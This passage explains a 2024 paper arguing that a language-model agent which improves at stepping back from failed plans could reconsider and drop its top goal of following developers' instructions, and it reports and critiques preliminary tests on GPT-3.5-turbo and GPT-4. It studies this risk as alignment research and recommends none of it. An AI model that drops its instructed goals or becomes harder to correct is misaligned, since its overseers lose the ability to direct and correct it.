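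An agent might also change its goals without editing any code. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) describe how this could happen to a language model that gets better at long tasks. They picture its plan as a stack of goals, each serving the one above. The top goal might be "follow the developers' instructions", followed by "find out why the model fails", "run this experiment" and, at the bottom, "fix the error in this file".

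On a long task, some of these plans will fail, and the agent has to *step back* to a higher goal and choose a different approach. Lucassen and colleagues propose that it should do so when planning afresh from any level of the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. If the agent steps back sooner, it wastes time arriving at the same plan again, and waiting longer means working on a plan it will abandon.

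A replanning rule that applies to every level of an agent's goals also applies to its top goal. Suppose an agent follows instructions only because it has never examined whether it wants to, and would stop if it did. Planning afresh from the top would then change its next action, so the rule would lead it to reconsider. The agent could therefore become misaligned by getting better at an ordinary planning skill. This argument holds only if the skill extends to the top goal and the agent would abandon that goal if it examined it.

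The argument is weakest when it reaches the top of the goal stack. An agent reconsidering an experiment can judge the alternatives by the goal that the experiment serves, but the top goal has no goal above it. A realistic agent with an explicit utility function would use that function to judge any change to it, and so would keep it. The argument is more plausible for an agent with many learned values, which could use some of them to judge the others. The outcome might then depend on which values the agent happened to start with.

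Lucassen and colleagues ran three preliminary tests on GPT-3.5-turbo and versions of GPT-4, models now several generations old. In one, the models had to solve quadratic equations that don't factor neatly. The researchers told them to begin by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. They then cut off each written solution at many points and asked the model whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became much more likely to answer yes shortly before the point where it had switched, roughly as the rule predicts, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. However, the answers changed considerably with the wording of the question, and the researchers had to choose a wording arbitrarily.

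In a second test, models had to find the best of three slot machines with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but no model reliably settled on the best machine, and the GPT-4 versions did not rank clearly against one another.

In the third test, the researchers looked for unstable preferences. The models repeatedly chose which of two cards they would rather have in the game Dominion. Some choices formed cycles, in which a model preferred card A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked whether to remove it, GPT-4 always chose to, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

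Lucassen and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models are more willing to revise preferences they have examined. But a card is only a means of winning the game, so a model that removes a cycle is correcting its strategy for a goal it already has. The test provides little evidence about whether a model would revise the goal itself. The researchers are unsure whether more consistent preferences, like GPT-4's, would make a model's good behaviour more stable or make the model harder to correct.

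People are a partial counterexample to the argument. A mathematician may abandon a dozen failed proofs in a week without asking whether to remain a mathematician. But people do question their careers after repeated failure, and an agent working on very hard problems would fail often. Developers could try to train an agent to recover quickly from recent mistakes without changing its higher goals, but the agent would then sometimes stay stuck on a bad plan until a person restarted it.
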